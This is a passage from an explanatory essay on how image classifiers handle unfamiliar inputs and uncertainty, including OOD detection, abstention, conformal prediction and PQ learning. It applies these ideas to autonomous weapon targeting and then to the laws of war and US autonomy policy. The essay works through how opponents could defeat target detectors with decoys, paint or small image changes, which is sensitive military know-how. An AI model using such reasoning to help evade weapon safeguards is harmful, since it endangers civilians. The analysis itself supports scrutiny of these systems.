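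Fang and colleagues showed that detection can still be unlearnable in some cases without such overlap, where no input could come from both groups. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger version, in which the algorithm fails even if it can take as many examples as it needs for each world. However many trucks a developer photographs, there are gaps between the examples, which don't show whether a gap contains more trucks or something new.

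Garov and Chaudhuri also identified assumptions that make detection possible. One is a minimum distance $\tau$ between every familiar and every unfamiliar input. A detector can then safely accept only inputs closer than $\tau$ to a training example, because no unfamiliar input can be that close. As examples accumulate, it accepts nearly all familiar inputs. Another sufficient assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and that the probability density of at least one group changes smoothly.

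Under either assumption, the number of examples needed may depend on the world, so the developer cannot set it in advance. If there is also a limit $R$ on how widely familiar inputs can spread, the same number of examples is enough for every world, but that number can be enormous. Covering a region of width $R$ in $d$ dimensions takes roughly $(R/\tau)^d$ examples. If $R$ is ten times $\tau$, that means 100 examples in two dimensions and $10^{20}$ in twenty. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so this is a worst case.

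In their theoretical work, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones, and detectors also do best on such images in tests. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A developer who relies on such a theorem has to show, with evidence beyond the training images, that its assumptions hold where the system will operate.

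### Learning from new inputs during use

A detector could collect the missing examples after deployment. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) picks likely outliers from unlabelled real-world data and trains a detector on them. Other detectors keep a growing memory of inputs they have classified as unfamiliar. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that when such a detector stores a familiar image by mistake, similar images score as less familiar, so it is more likely to store them too. In tests where unfamiliar inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the memory ended up being familiar inputs, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

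Balachandran's solution compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of familiar examples before storing it in memory. In the main tests, wrong entries never exceeded 11.1% of the memory, and the protection provably holds even if an opponent chooses the inputs. However, the solution only prevents damage, and the protected detector ranked inputs no better than one that never learned from new data.

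A detector that never changes has another weakness. One with a threshold meant to flag 10% of familiar inputs flagged 19.4%, because the new familiar data differed slightly from the training data. No method can fully correct this without labels. Suppose a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar and looks exactly like the most unusual share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs. The same stream of images could also come from harmless changes in familiar objects, and in that case the detector may flag at most a share $\alpha$ of it. It can therefore catch at most

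$$\kappa=\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the unfamiliar inputs. With $\alpha=0.10$ and $\pi=0.05$, the limit is 69%. If $\pi$ rises to 0.5, it falls to 18%, so the guarantee is weakest when a unit arrives somewhere full of unfamiliar vehicles.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

An attacker can optimise an image against the detector as well as the classifier. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes two such attacks. One makes small changes to an unfamiliar input so that it scores as familiar, and the other makes a familiar input score as unfamiliar. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which attacks on both kinds of input significantly reduced detection accuracy.

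One change can fool both the classifier and the detector if they use the same raw class numbers. Suppose the detector flags an unfamiliar object with raw numbers of −6, −7 and −9, which give an energy score of 5.65. If an attacker finds a change that raises the first number to 4, the energy falls to −4.00, close to the −4.35 of the familiar truck in the earlier example. The softmax score for the first class also rises to almost 1, so the system would confidently report a familiar target.

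Adversarial training of the classifier doesn't necessarily protect the detector. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example and concludes that training must include attacks on both familiar images and sample outliers. The developer then again faces the problem of choosing outliers, because an attacker can start from one that doesn't resemble the samples.

An opponent can also manage without optimisation by building several decoys and keeping the one that works. Suppose a detector passes only 1.2% of unfamiliar objects, the rate that the best detector achieved on plants. If the opponent can test 100 different designs on a captured copy, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

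$$1-(1-0.012)^{100}\approx 0.70$$

The opponent would then deploy only that design, and the detector would miss it almost every time. Similar designs would tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance could be lower. But one of the assumptions that make detection learnable is a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a decoy maker tries to eliminate that distance.

Making a familiar target look strange may be easier. If a weapon holds fire whenever its detector raises an alarm, an army could protect its tanks by painting stripes on them. The developers could raise the alarm threshold so that painted tanks pass as familiar, but then more unfamiliar civilian vehicles would pass too.

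## Does abstaining when uncertain make the remaining decisions safe?

Besides flagging unfamiliar images, a system can abstain, or decline to decide, whenever its label is too uncertain, whatever the reason. A selective classifier is a classifier with a rule for when to abstain. Abstaining reduces the number of wrong decisions, but under new conditions the remaining decisions can be wrong more often than before.

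### When it pays to abstain

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for abstaining. Let $p$ be the probability that the label is right, $C_W$ the cost of acting on a wrong label and $C_A$ the cost of abstaining. If acting on a right label costs nothing, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_W$, so the system should act only when

$$1-p<\frac{C_A}{C_W}$$

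If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should act when $p$ exceeds 0.8. It does not need to know $p$ exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96.

If a wrong strike is 1,000 times as bad as holding fire, the score $p$ must exceed 0.999 to justify a strike. Suppose that in a new region only 97% of labels with a score of 0.999 are right. The expected loss from acting on one is then $0.03\times 1{,}000$, or 30 times the loss from abstaining. Yet the score is off by only 0.029, which most calibration tests would count as good. Even on familiar images, the ConvNeXt classifier had an average calibration error of 0.016 after temperature scaling, which is 16 times the error rate this rule tolerates.

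*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact probabilities Chow's rule requires are impossible to know in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a classifier is more overconfident about military trucks than about civilian ones, the developer can require a higher score for "military truck". This works only if the developer knows which classes the errors affect.

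Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from how often it abstains. Let $R(t)$ be the share of images it rejects when it tolerates an error probability of up to $t$. Its errors, as a share of all images, are then

$$E(t)=-\int_0^t s\,dR(s)$$

Suppose raising the tolerated risk from 0.001 to 0.01 lets the system decide on another 500 images. Each has an error probability between those values, so together they add between 0.5 and 5 expected errors. This calculation is attractive in the field because it needs no labelled images. But it relies on the system's own probabilities, which can be as misleading as those of the Air Force missile recogniser.

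### How close a classifier comes to a perfect ranking

Coverage is the share of inputs that a selective classifier labels, and selective accuracy is the share of those labels that are right. Lowering coverage should raise selective accuracy if the classifier gives its wrong labels the lowest scores.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an "oracle" that accepts every right label before any wrong one. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ when it labels everything, the oracle's selective accuracy at coverage $c$ is

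$$A^*(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a\end{cases}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The oracle makes no errors up to a coverage of 90%, and at 95% its selective accuracy is 900/950, or 94.7%. If the real classifier labels 800 images and gets 24 of them wrong, its selective accuracy is 97%, which is 0.03 below the oracle's. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference the selective-classification gap and trace it to five sources:

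$$\text{gap}(c)\le\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

| Term | Source of the gap | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | ambiguous images or labels | two annotators disagree about a blurred truck | cleaner or repeated labels |
| approx | a model too simple for the task | a small network cannot learn the difference between two hulls | a larger model |
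| rank | scores in the wrong order | a wrong label scores higher than a right one | ensembles, or scores that use the network's features |
| stat | too few test images | a developer sets the threshold on 50 images | more validation images |
| misc | imperfect training and distribution shift | snow | training for shift, or adaptation to it |

The terms overlap, since a better model often ranks its labels better too. The gap also treats every error as equally bad, but in a decision to strike, some errors are worse than others. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the gap would need to be extended before it could be applied to decisions where errors differ in severity.

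### Why recalibration rarely changes which inputs pass

Many recalibration methods change a system's confidence scores but keep them in the same order. If the system accepts the 800 highest-scoring images out of 1,000, it accepts the same 800 before and after recalibration, with the same errors. If it uses a fixed threshold such as 0.999, recalibration can change how many images pass, but not how they are ranked. The scores better match how often the labels are correct, but the system is no better at telling its correct labels from its wrong ones.

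Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two images, one with raw numbers −2, −3 and −3 and the other with 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher top score without scaling (0.576 to 0.512), but the second does with a constant of 3 (0.428 to 0.411). Such swaps are rare because they require a particular pattern of raw numbers. In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged.

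Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning sorts scores into a few groups and gives every image in a group the same score, so the system can only choose among those images at random.

To improve the ranking, a method has to use new information about each image. In the CIFAR-100 tests, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. A developer can also train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. If the second model predicts these mistakes better than the first model's confidence does, the ranking still contains avoidable errors.

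### What happens to the ranking when conditions change

Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention under shift on CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs with added corruption, and on Camelyon17, the tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital. As the shift grew, selective accuracy fell further below the oracle's curve. They conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy images and that the classifiers had become confidently wrong. The gap may have widened partly because the classifiers made more errors, since a ranking of the same quality then lets more of them through.

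The earlier classifier that relied partly on the background shows how abstention can fail. It was right about 98% of trucks in their usual surroundings but only 24% of those in other surroundings. Suppose it now abstains unless its score is at least two standard deviations from the boundary between the two labels. On familiar images, coverage drops to 53% and accuracy rises from 95% to 99%.

The same rule has a very different effect in a region where civilians park among trees. Without abstention, the classifier labels 760 of 1,000 civilian trucks as military. With abstention, it labels only about 101 of the trucks, but it labels 98 of those as military. Abstaining prevents most of the errors, but 97% of the remaining decisions are wrong. The classifier still labels the images with the most strongly misleading backgrounds, and testing on a validation set from familiar places would show only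 the improvement.

Android malware detection provides evidence from a real and lasting shift in another field. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten classifiers and four versions of a further system on 30 months of apps. Malware changes because its writers adapt and because ordinary apps change. Each month, analysts labelled between 50 and 400 apps for retraining, and the system could abstain on about the same number. The researchers reset the abstention threshold every month using the unlabelled scores from the previous six months.

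For most classifiers, abstaining lowered the F1 score on the apps they still labeled. F1, which reflects both misses and false alarms, can fall even when the error rate falls. Suppose a system checks 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malware, and makes 20 misses and 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. If it abstains on 30 malware apps that it had caught, 5 that it had missed and 5 false alarms, errors drop from 4% to 3.1% of the apps it labels, but F1 drops to 0.77. If a targeting system had this fault, most of the objects it held fire on because of uncertainty would be real targets.

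Resetting the threshold on new unlabelled data can control how often a system abstains, but it cannot fix a bad confidence ranking. With one method, CADE, errors were concentrated among the apps that looked most typical, so rejecting unusual apps removed the wrong ones. The classifier with the highest F1 was never the one with the most reliable confidence ranking, so a buyer could not use F1 to choose the best system for abstention.

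### Ranking by the odds of being right

The best possible score for abstention follows from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply it to selective classification. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of image $x$ among those the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it gets wrong. The best score is the ratio

$$s(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

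A threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong labels for any share of correct labels that a developer is willing to lose. Nobody knows the two densities, so Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from training images. One of their scores compares an image's distance to the nearest training images that the classifier labelled correctly with its distance to the nearest ones it mislabelled. If the first distance is 2 and the second is 4, the image is probably safe to accept.

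They combine this score with the difference between the two highest raw class numbers. Temperature scaling cannot change how images rank by this difference. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, the difference is 1 for the first image and 0.1 for the second, so the first ranks higher at any temperature.

The table shows results for a CLIP model. A value of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 1 is the result of abstaining at random. Each of the last three columns covers a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and altered or unusual images.

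| Score | ImageNet | With corrupted images | With sketches | With objects in odd positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.542 | 0.328 | 0.524 | 0.268 |
| Energy | 0.901 | 1.59 | 0.975 | 1.43 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.643 | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.390 |
| Difference between top two | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.214 |
| Distance to right and wrong examples | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.272 | 0.252 |
| The last two combined | 0.187 | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.186 |

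The combined score clearly improves on softmax, and its ranking held up well under these shifts. The energy score, which outperforms softmax at detecting some unfamiliar objects, did worse than random abstention in two of the four tests. Reusing an OOD detector to decide when to abstain could therefore make the system more dangerous.

The error rate can rise even when the ranking stays stable. With the combined score, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 4.0% on ImageNet and 11.3% when the test included corrupted images. This average doesn't show whether errors among the most confident labels ever fall to one in 1,000, as a strict threshold for a strike requires. The method learns to recognize errors from mistakes on training images, so a new disguise could cause errors unlike any of those.

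### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. The developer takes $n$ labelled images that the classifier did not train on and records, for each one, 1 minus the score of the correct label. Let $q$ be the value at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ when these numbers are in ascending order. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at least $1-q$. It then satisfies

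$$P(\text{set contains the correct label})\ge 1-\alpha$$

The truck from the first example has scores of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so with $q=0.8$ it gets the set "military truck or civilian truck". A cautious system would abstain because the set contains more than one label.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a bad one. It assumes only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that the $n$ labelled images and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new image is then equally likely to take any position in the ranking. This reasoning fails if the new image comes from another region or if an opponent has chosen it. The guarantee also fails for an image of a harvester if the system has no "harvester" label, because no set of its labels can contain the correct one.

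Even without a shift, the guarantee does not cover the decisions that remain after abstention. With $\alpha=0.01$, about 10 of every 1,000 prediction sets may lack the correct label. If the system acts only on the 100 images whose sets contain a single label, all 10 errors could be among them, and 10% of its actions would be wrong.

There are two well-known ways to recover some of the guarantee after a shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 how to handle covariate shift by giving each labelled image the weight

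$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

so that images typical of the new conditions count for more. This restores the full guarantee if the developer knows the weights and the labelled images include the new conditions. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 labelled images show snow and the system now sees nothing but snow. The other 990 get no weight, and with 10 images the method cannot guarantee more than 10/11, or about 91%, without including every label in the set.

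Gibbs and Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021. After each image, it updates the error level it aims for:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set lacked the correct label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. Over time the error rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of images, even one that an opponent chooses. But someone has to supply the correct label after each decision, and the sets grow only after an error. With $\gamma=0.01$ and a starting level of 0.01, the proof guarantees an average error rate within one percentage point of the target only after 10,000 labelled images. A developer could use the method for parcel sorting, but a strike force would have to make and verify thousands of decisions before it had that guarantee.

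Conformal scores can still be useful when the guarantee no longer applies. In malware tests by Herzog and colleagues, four versions of the Transcendent system used these scores, with separate thresholds for malware and ordinary apps. Abstaining raised F1 at every monthly limit for all four versions, but for only one of the other methods.

### A guarantee that holds for any input

The most ambitious theory of abstention makes no assumption about how new inputs differ from old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) calls it PQ learning, where $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the distribution in use. The learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled examples from $Q$. It must rarely abstain on inputs from $P$ and rarely mislabel an input from $Q$ that it classifies.

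The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for another rule that fits all the training labels but disagrees with the classifier on many of the new inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule remains. This limits errors because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If the correct rule disagreed with the classifier on many accepted inputs, the search would have found it.

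In one version of the theorem, an opponent who knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm may replace any number of the new inputs. For $n$ training examples and $n$ new inputs, with high probability,

$$\text{errors}\le\epsilon,\qquad \text{rejected ordinary inputs}\lesssim\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{\epsilon n}$$

The number $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. This result holds even when the opponent can substitute anything, whereas adversarial training and certified defences protect only against limited changes to an image.

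The unlabelled inputs are essential to it. An opponent who finds one image that a classifier mislabels can send it repeatedly, and a fixed abstention rule will accept every copy. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this by filling half of a test set of handwritten letters with near-copies of a few misclassified ones, each differing by one barely altered pixel. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier, rejected 21% of ordinary letters and only 24% of this test set, and it mislabelled the copies. A simple version of their method compared the new letters with the training letters, detected the unusual cluster and rejected most of it.

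A weapon would have trouble meeting this requirement. A unit could film an area for days and run the algorithm on the footage before firing. But the guarantee would cover only inputs like those in the footage, and the opponent could bring out a new decoy afterwards. The unit also can't undo a strike when the pattern becomes clear hours later, the way a website can remove an offensive image.

The theorem also requires that the correct labelling rule stays the same and is among the candidates. The first condition fails if pickup trucks that used to carry crops now carry fighters. If the second fails and the best candidate is wrong about 1% of inputs in both places, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below 3.5%.

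The algorithm also needs a lot of data. With $d=10$ and a limit of one error per 1,000 inputs, it may reject up to 42% of ordinary inputs after training on a million examples. With 100 million examples, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Modern neural networks usually have a $d$ far larger than 10.

Nor does the theory limit how many inputs the system rejects in a new place. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that

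$$\text{rejections in use}\le\text{rejections in training}+\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a desert that looks nothing like the training data, the system may reject every input. If an opponent alters 60% of the inputs, the system may reject all of those too.

Heavy rejection also weakens the error guarantee, which counts errors as a share of all inputs. A limit of one error per 1,000 inputs allows 10 wrong labels among 10,000. If the system accepts only 100 of those inputs, 10% of its decisions could be wrong. There would still be few wrong strikes, but no individual strike would meet the 0.999 threshold.

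*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for PQ learning when the rule is a list of alternatives, such as "tracks and a turret, or wheels and a launcher". The algorithm looks for statistics that are much larger among the new inputs than among training inputs with the same predicted label, then removes the inputs responsible. With $s$ alternatives and $d$ yes-or-no features, the running time falls from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to about $d^{\log^2 s}$.

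This speed requires a known and well-behaved training distribution, such as one in which every combination of features is equally common, and photographs of vehicles don't fit that description. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that without such an assumption, PQ learning of even very simple rules is as hard as a problem that most theorists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Their guarantee also weakens quickly when the labels contain errors. If the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of training examples and the system may reject only 1% of familiar inputs, the guarantee allows errors on slightly more than 20% of new inputs.

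*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to sequences of actions, such as steering a car. The system learns from recordings of an expert's actions in one environment and from recordings without the actions in another. It continues only while a small group of alternative policies, all consistent with the training data, agree on the next action. The number of recordings it needs does not grow with the length of the sequence if the total possible loss stays the same.

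Goel and colleagues observe that a policy that always stops would be perfectly safe by their definition but useless. Their measure of harm includes only what happens before the system stops. That suits a car that can pull over, but a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash that the measure does not include.

### The price of abstaining

If a weapon holds fire whenever its classifier is uncertain, an opponent can stop it from firing with a smaller change to the image than a wrong label would require. Suppose that in the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, the raw number for "military truck" is 8 higher than the one for "civilian truck", which gives a score of 0.9997. The opponent would have to shift every pixel by 0.08, or about 20 of 255 brightness levels, to change the label. A shift of only 0.011, or about three levels, would push the score below a threshold of 0.999,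 and a stricter threshold would require an even smaller shift.

People with control over the model can also misuse abstention. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, showed that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. A lender could make its model report low confidence for people it would rather not serve. A saboteur at a weapons supplier might lower a model's confidence in its labels for one type of enemy vehicle. Rabanser's defence checks whether stated confidence matches accuracy on a reference set, and uses cryptography to verify that the operator is running the model that passed the check. This could catch the saboteur's change only if the reference set included that type of vehicle.

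For a defensive system, abstention may be the most dangerous choice. Under Chow's rule with two possible labels, abstaining is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as an error, because the likelier label has at least a 50% chance of being right. If failing to fire at a missile is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, holding fire on an object with a 50% chance of being a missile has nine times the expected harm of firing. The developer could make firing the default when the system is unsure, but then poor visibility or deliberate interference would lead to more shots at friendly or civilian aircraft. Waiting for more certainty also delays the response, as Uber's programmed pause before emergency braking did in Tempe.

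Hospitals can usually let a system abstain, although some patients then wait longer for a result. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand who used a Google system to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs, and found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. According to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, the system was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while sending photographs to a specialist could take up to ten weeks. If such a system abstained on one photograph in five, four in five patients could get a result the same day, and the rest could wait up to ten weeks. A nurse can at least try to take a better photograph, but a drone crew has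 no control over whether the truck it is watching stays in fog.

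## What do the laws of war and military policy demand of a target classifier?

The law also limits when an armed force may act on an uncertain label. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but customary law, which binds all states, also requires armed forces to distinguish military from civilian targets and to verify them.

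### The rules that bear on classification

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a bridge or a pickup truck qualifies only through its location, purpose or use. A classifier can therefore label a pickup correctly without establishing whether it is a military objective.

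If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools.

Under Article 57, anyone who plans or orders an attack must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If a drone has no radio link, as investigators concluded about the one in Zaporizhzhia, nobody can call it off after launch, so only its own software could stop the attack.

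### Why the law sets no error rate

The drafters of the treaty considered a stricter duty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed that attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military. Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on requiring what is "feasible". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the result is a duty of conduct. An attacker who takes every feasible step and still hits a bus has not necessarily broken the rule, but one who skips an easy check may have broken it even if the target turns out to be a tank.

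What is feasible depends on circumstances such as the risk to troops and the other demands on reconnaissance aircraft. A classifier that is wrong 2% of the time might therefore be acceptable where nothing better is available. Sari argues that, other things being equal, the duty requires using an operator if one could review the video and classify the target more accurately without losing it.

With a fixed error rate, the share of strikes that are correct would also depend on the mix of military and civilian objects in the area. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If a group of these drones searched an area with 10 armoured vehicles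 and 10 buses, they would strike about 10 vehicles and 1 bus, so 91% of their strikes would be correct. With 200 buses in the area, they would strike about 20 buses, and only 33% of their strikes would be correct.

Trumbull suggests sending the drones at night, when school buses are empty, and keeping them at least 500 feet from schools. This would protect children, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object. The commander would also need to know that the 99% figure holds in the dark. Avoiding schools would require an accurate list of them, which American forces reportedly lacked in Minab.

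### From doubt to a confidence score

States disagree about how much doubt should prevent an attack. The table shows the standards that Sari collected.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary | even slight doubt requires more information |
| France and Spain | reasonable certainty that the target is military |
| Norway | more likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
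| United States | an honest, good-faith belief, and more than speculation |

Only Norway's wording translates directly into a number, a probability above 0.5. Many lawyers reject the ICRC's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, and follows the legal scholars Schmitt and Schauss, who argue that the required certainty depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would cause.

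That view has the same form as the rule for firing given earlier, under which a threshold of 0.5 is correct only if a wrongful strike is no worse than a missed target. Norway's standard, taken alone, would therefore imply that the two are equally bad. No treaty states how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target.

Some lawyers question whether a machine could apply the presumption of civilian status, because the treaty refers to "doubt", which they take to mean a human state of mind. Sari disagrees, arguing that a weapon does what the presumption requires if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low. In his view, the remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would accept the confidence threshold.

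This works only if the score reflects how likely the classifier is to be wrong. The Air Force missile recogniser would have passed a threshold of 0.9 on many inputs while being correct about a quarter of the time. A three-class detector may give a harvester a very high score for one of its classes because it has no "harvester" class. A reasonable commander would therefore have to doubt the score whenever conditions differ from those in the tests. The US military's law of war manual supports this, since the first precaution it lists is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information used to assess a target.

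### A duty that attaches to each object

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object the weapon will hit is that target. The last task matters most for a classifier. Commanders may know that rocket launchers are military objectives, but they still have to verify that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

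The duty also continues until the attack. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals require planners to keep checking the intelligence behind a target even after it is on an approved list. Norway's manual also requires soldiers who lose sight of a person they intend to attack to identify that person again. A drone that loses sight of a truck behind trees and then detects another one would need a similar check.

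If a weapon chooses its own target, nobody can complete this verification at launch, because there is no specific object to verify yet. The machine must therefore do part of it. Sari compares two weapons. The first, Israel's Harpy drone, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signals and dives at the source of a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone breaks off the attack. The feature it detects, a hostile radar signal, is also what puts the source in the target category.

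The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, matches camera images against features that its software has learned. In standard use, an operator assigns each bomb a target, but Sari considers a version that searches for several types of vehicle by itself. That version's reliability would depend on how closely the learned features track what makes an object a lawful target. Shortcuts therefore create a legal problem. If the software has learned to identify military trucks by the forest around them, it will wrongly verify a civilian truck among trees as a lawful target.

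The ICRC holds that machines may perform technical tasks but only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the person who activates the weapon must assess every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of use. The ICRC therefore wants limits on targets, area and duration. Sari objects that this person cannot verify a target the weapon has not yet found. He argues that if only people may verify targets, every autonomous weapon is illegal, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe.

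His alternative would let the machine perform any part of the duty that it can perform to the legal standard. This is more consistent, but it makes legality depend on test results. It also requires the machine to be reliable for the particular object it attacks, and average reliability over many objects is only indirect evidence of that.

Proportionality raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage before the weapon has selected a target. Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its data to a person, which takes time. It can assess proportionality itself, which few experts think current AI can do. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be at risk. The third option depends on the detector, because the weapon will not break off for a person the detector misses.

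### What US policy requires

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The main document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people can exercise this judgment when they decide how, when and where to use the weapon, and need not control it manually.

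The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone sent to find and attack any tank of a given model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

The testing requirements address many of the problems that researchers have found in classifiers. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The definition of failure includes errors due to spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data, which might be necessary if an opponent repaints its trucks. Once the weapon is in service, the armed forces must watch for changes in its surroundings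 that require more testing.

These requirements are demanding, but the directive does not state how often a weapon may be wrong. It requires "sufficient confidence" and a risk of unintended attacks at "acceptable levels", and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none itself.

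Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The three include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff each time. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. Moving a weapon from Europe to the Pacific or encountering a new enemy disguise could qualify, but the directive does not define "substantially".

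Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and drones can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them, but they still have to pass the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress must now receive notice of any such waiver.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. This could mean that no proposed weapon was autonomous enough to need the review, or that officials had granted waivers.

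### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, there is no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public.

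The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers. It also requires military AI to be reliable and robust, and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Read literally, that means good performance under distribution shift, a higher standard than most published classifiers meet. But the memorandum does not specify what level is enough. It ordered officials to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, and those could eventually supply numbers.

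The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly.

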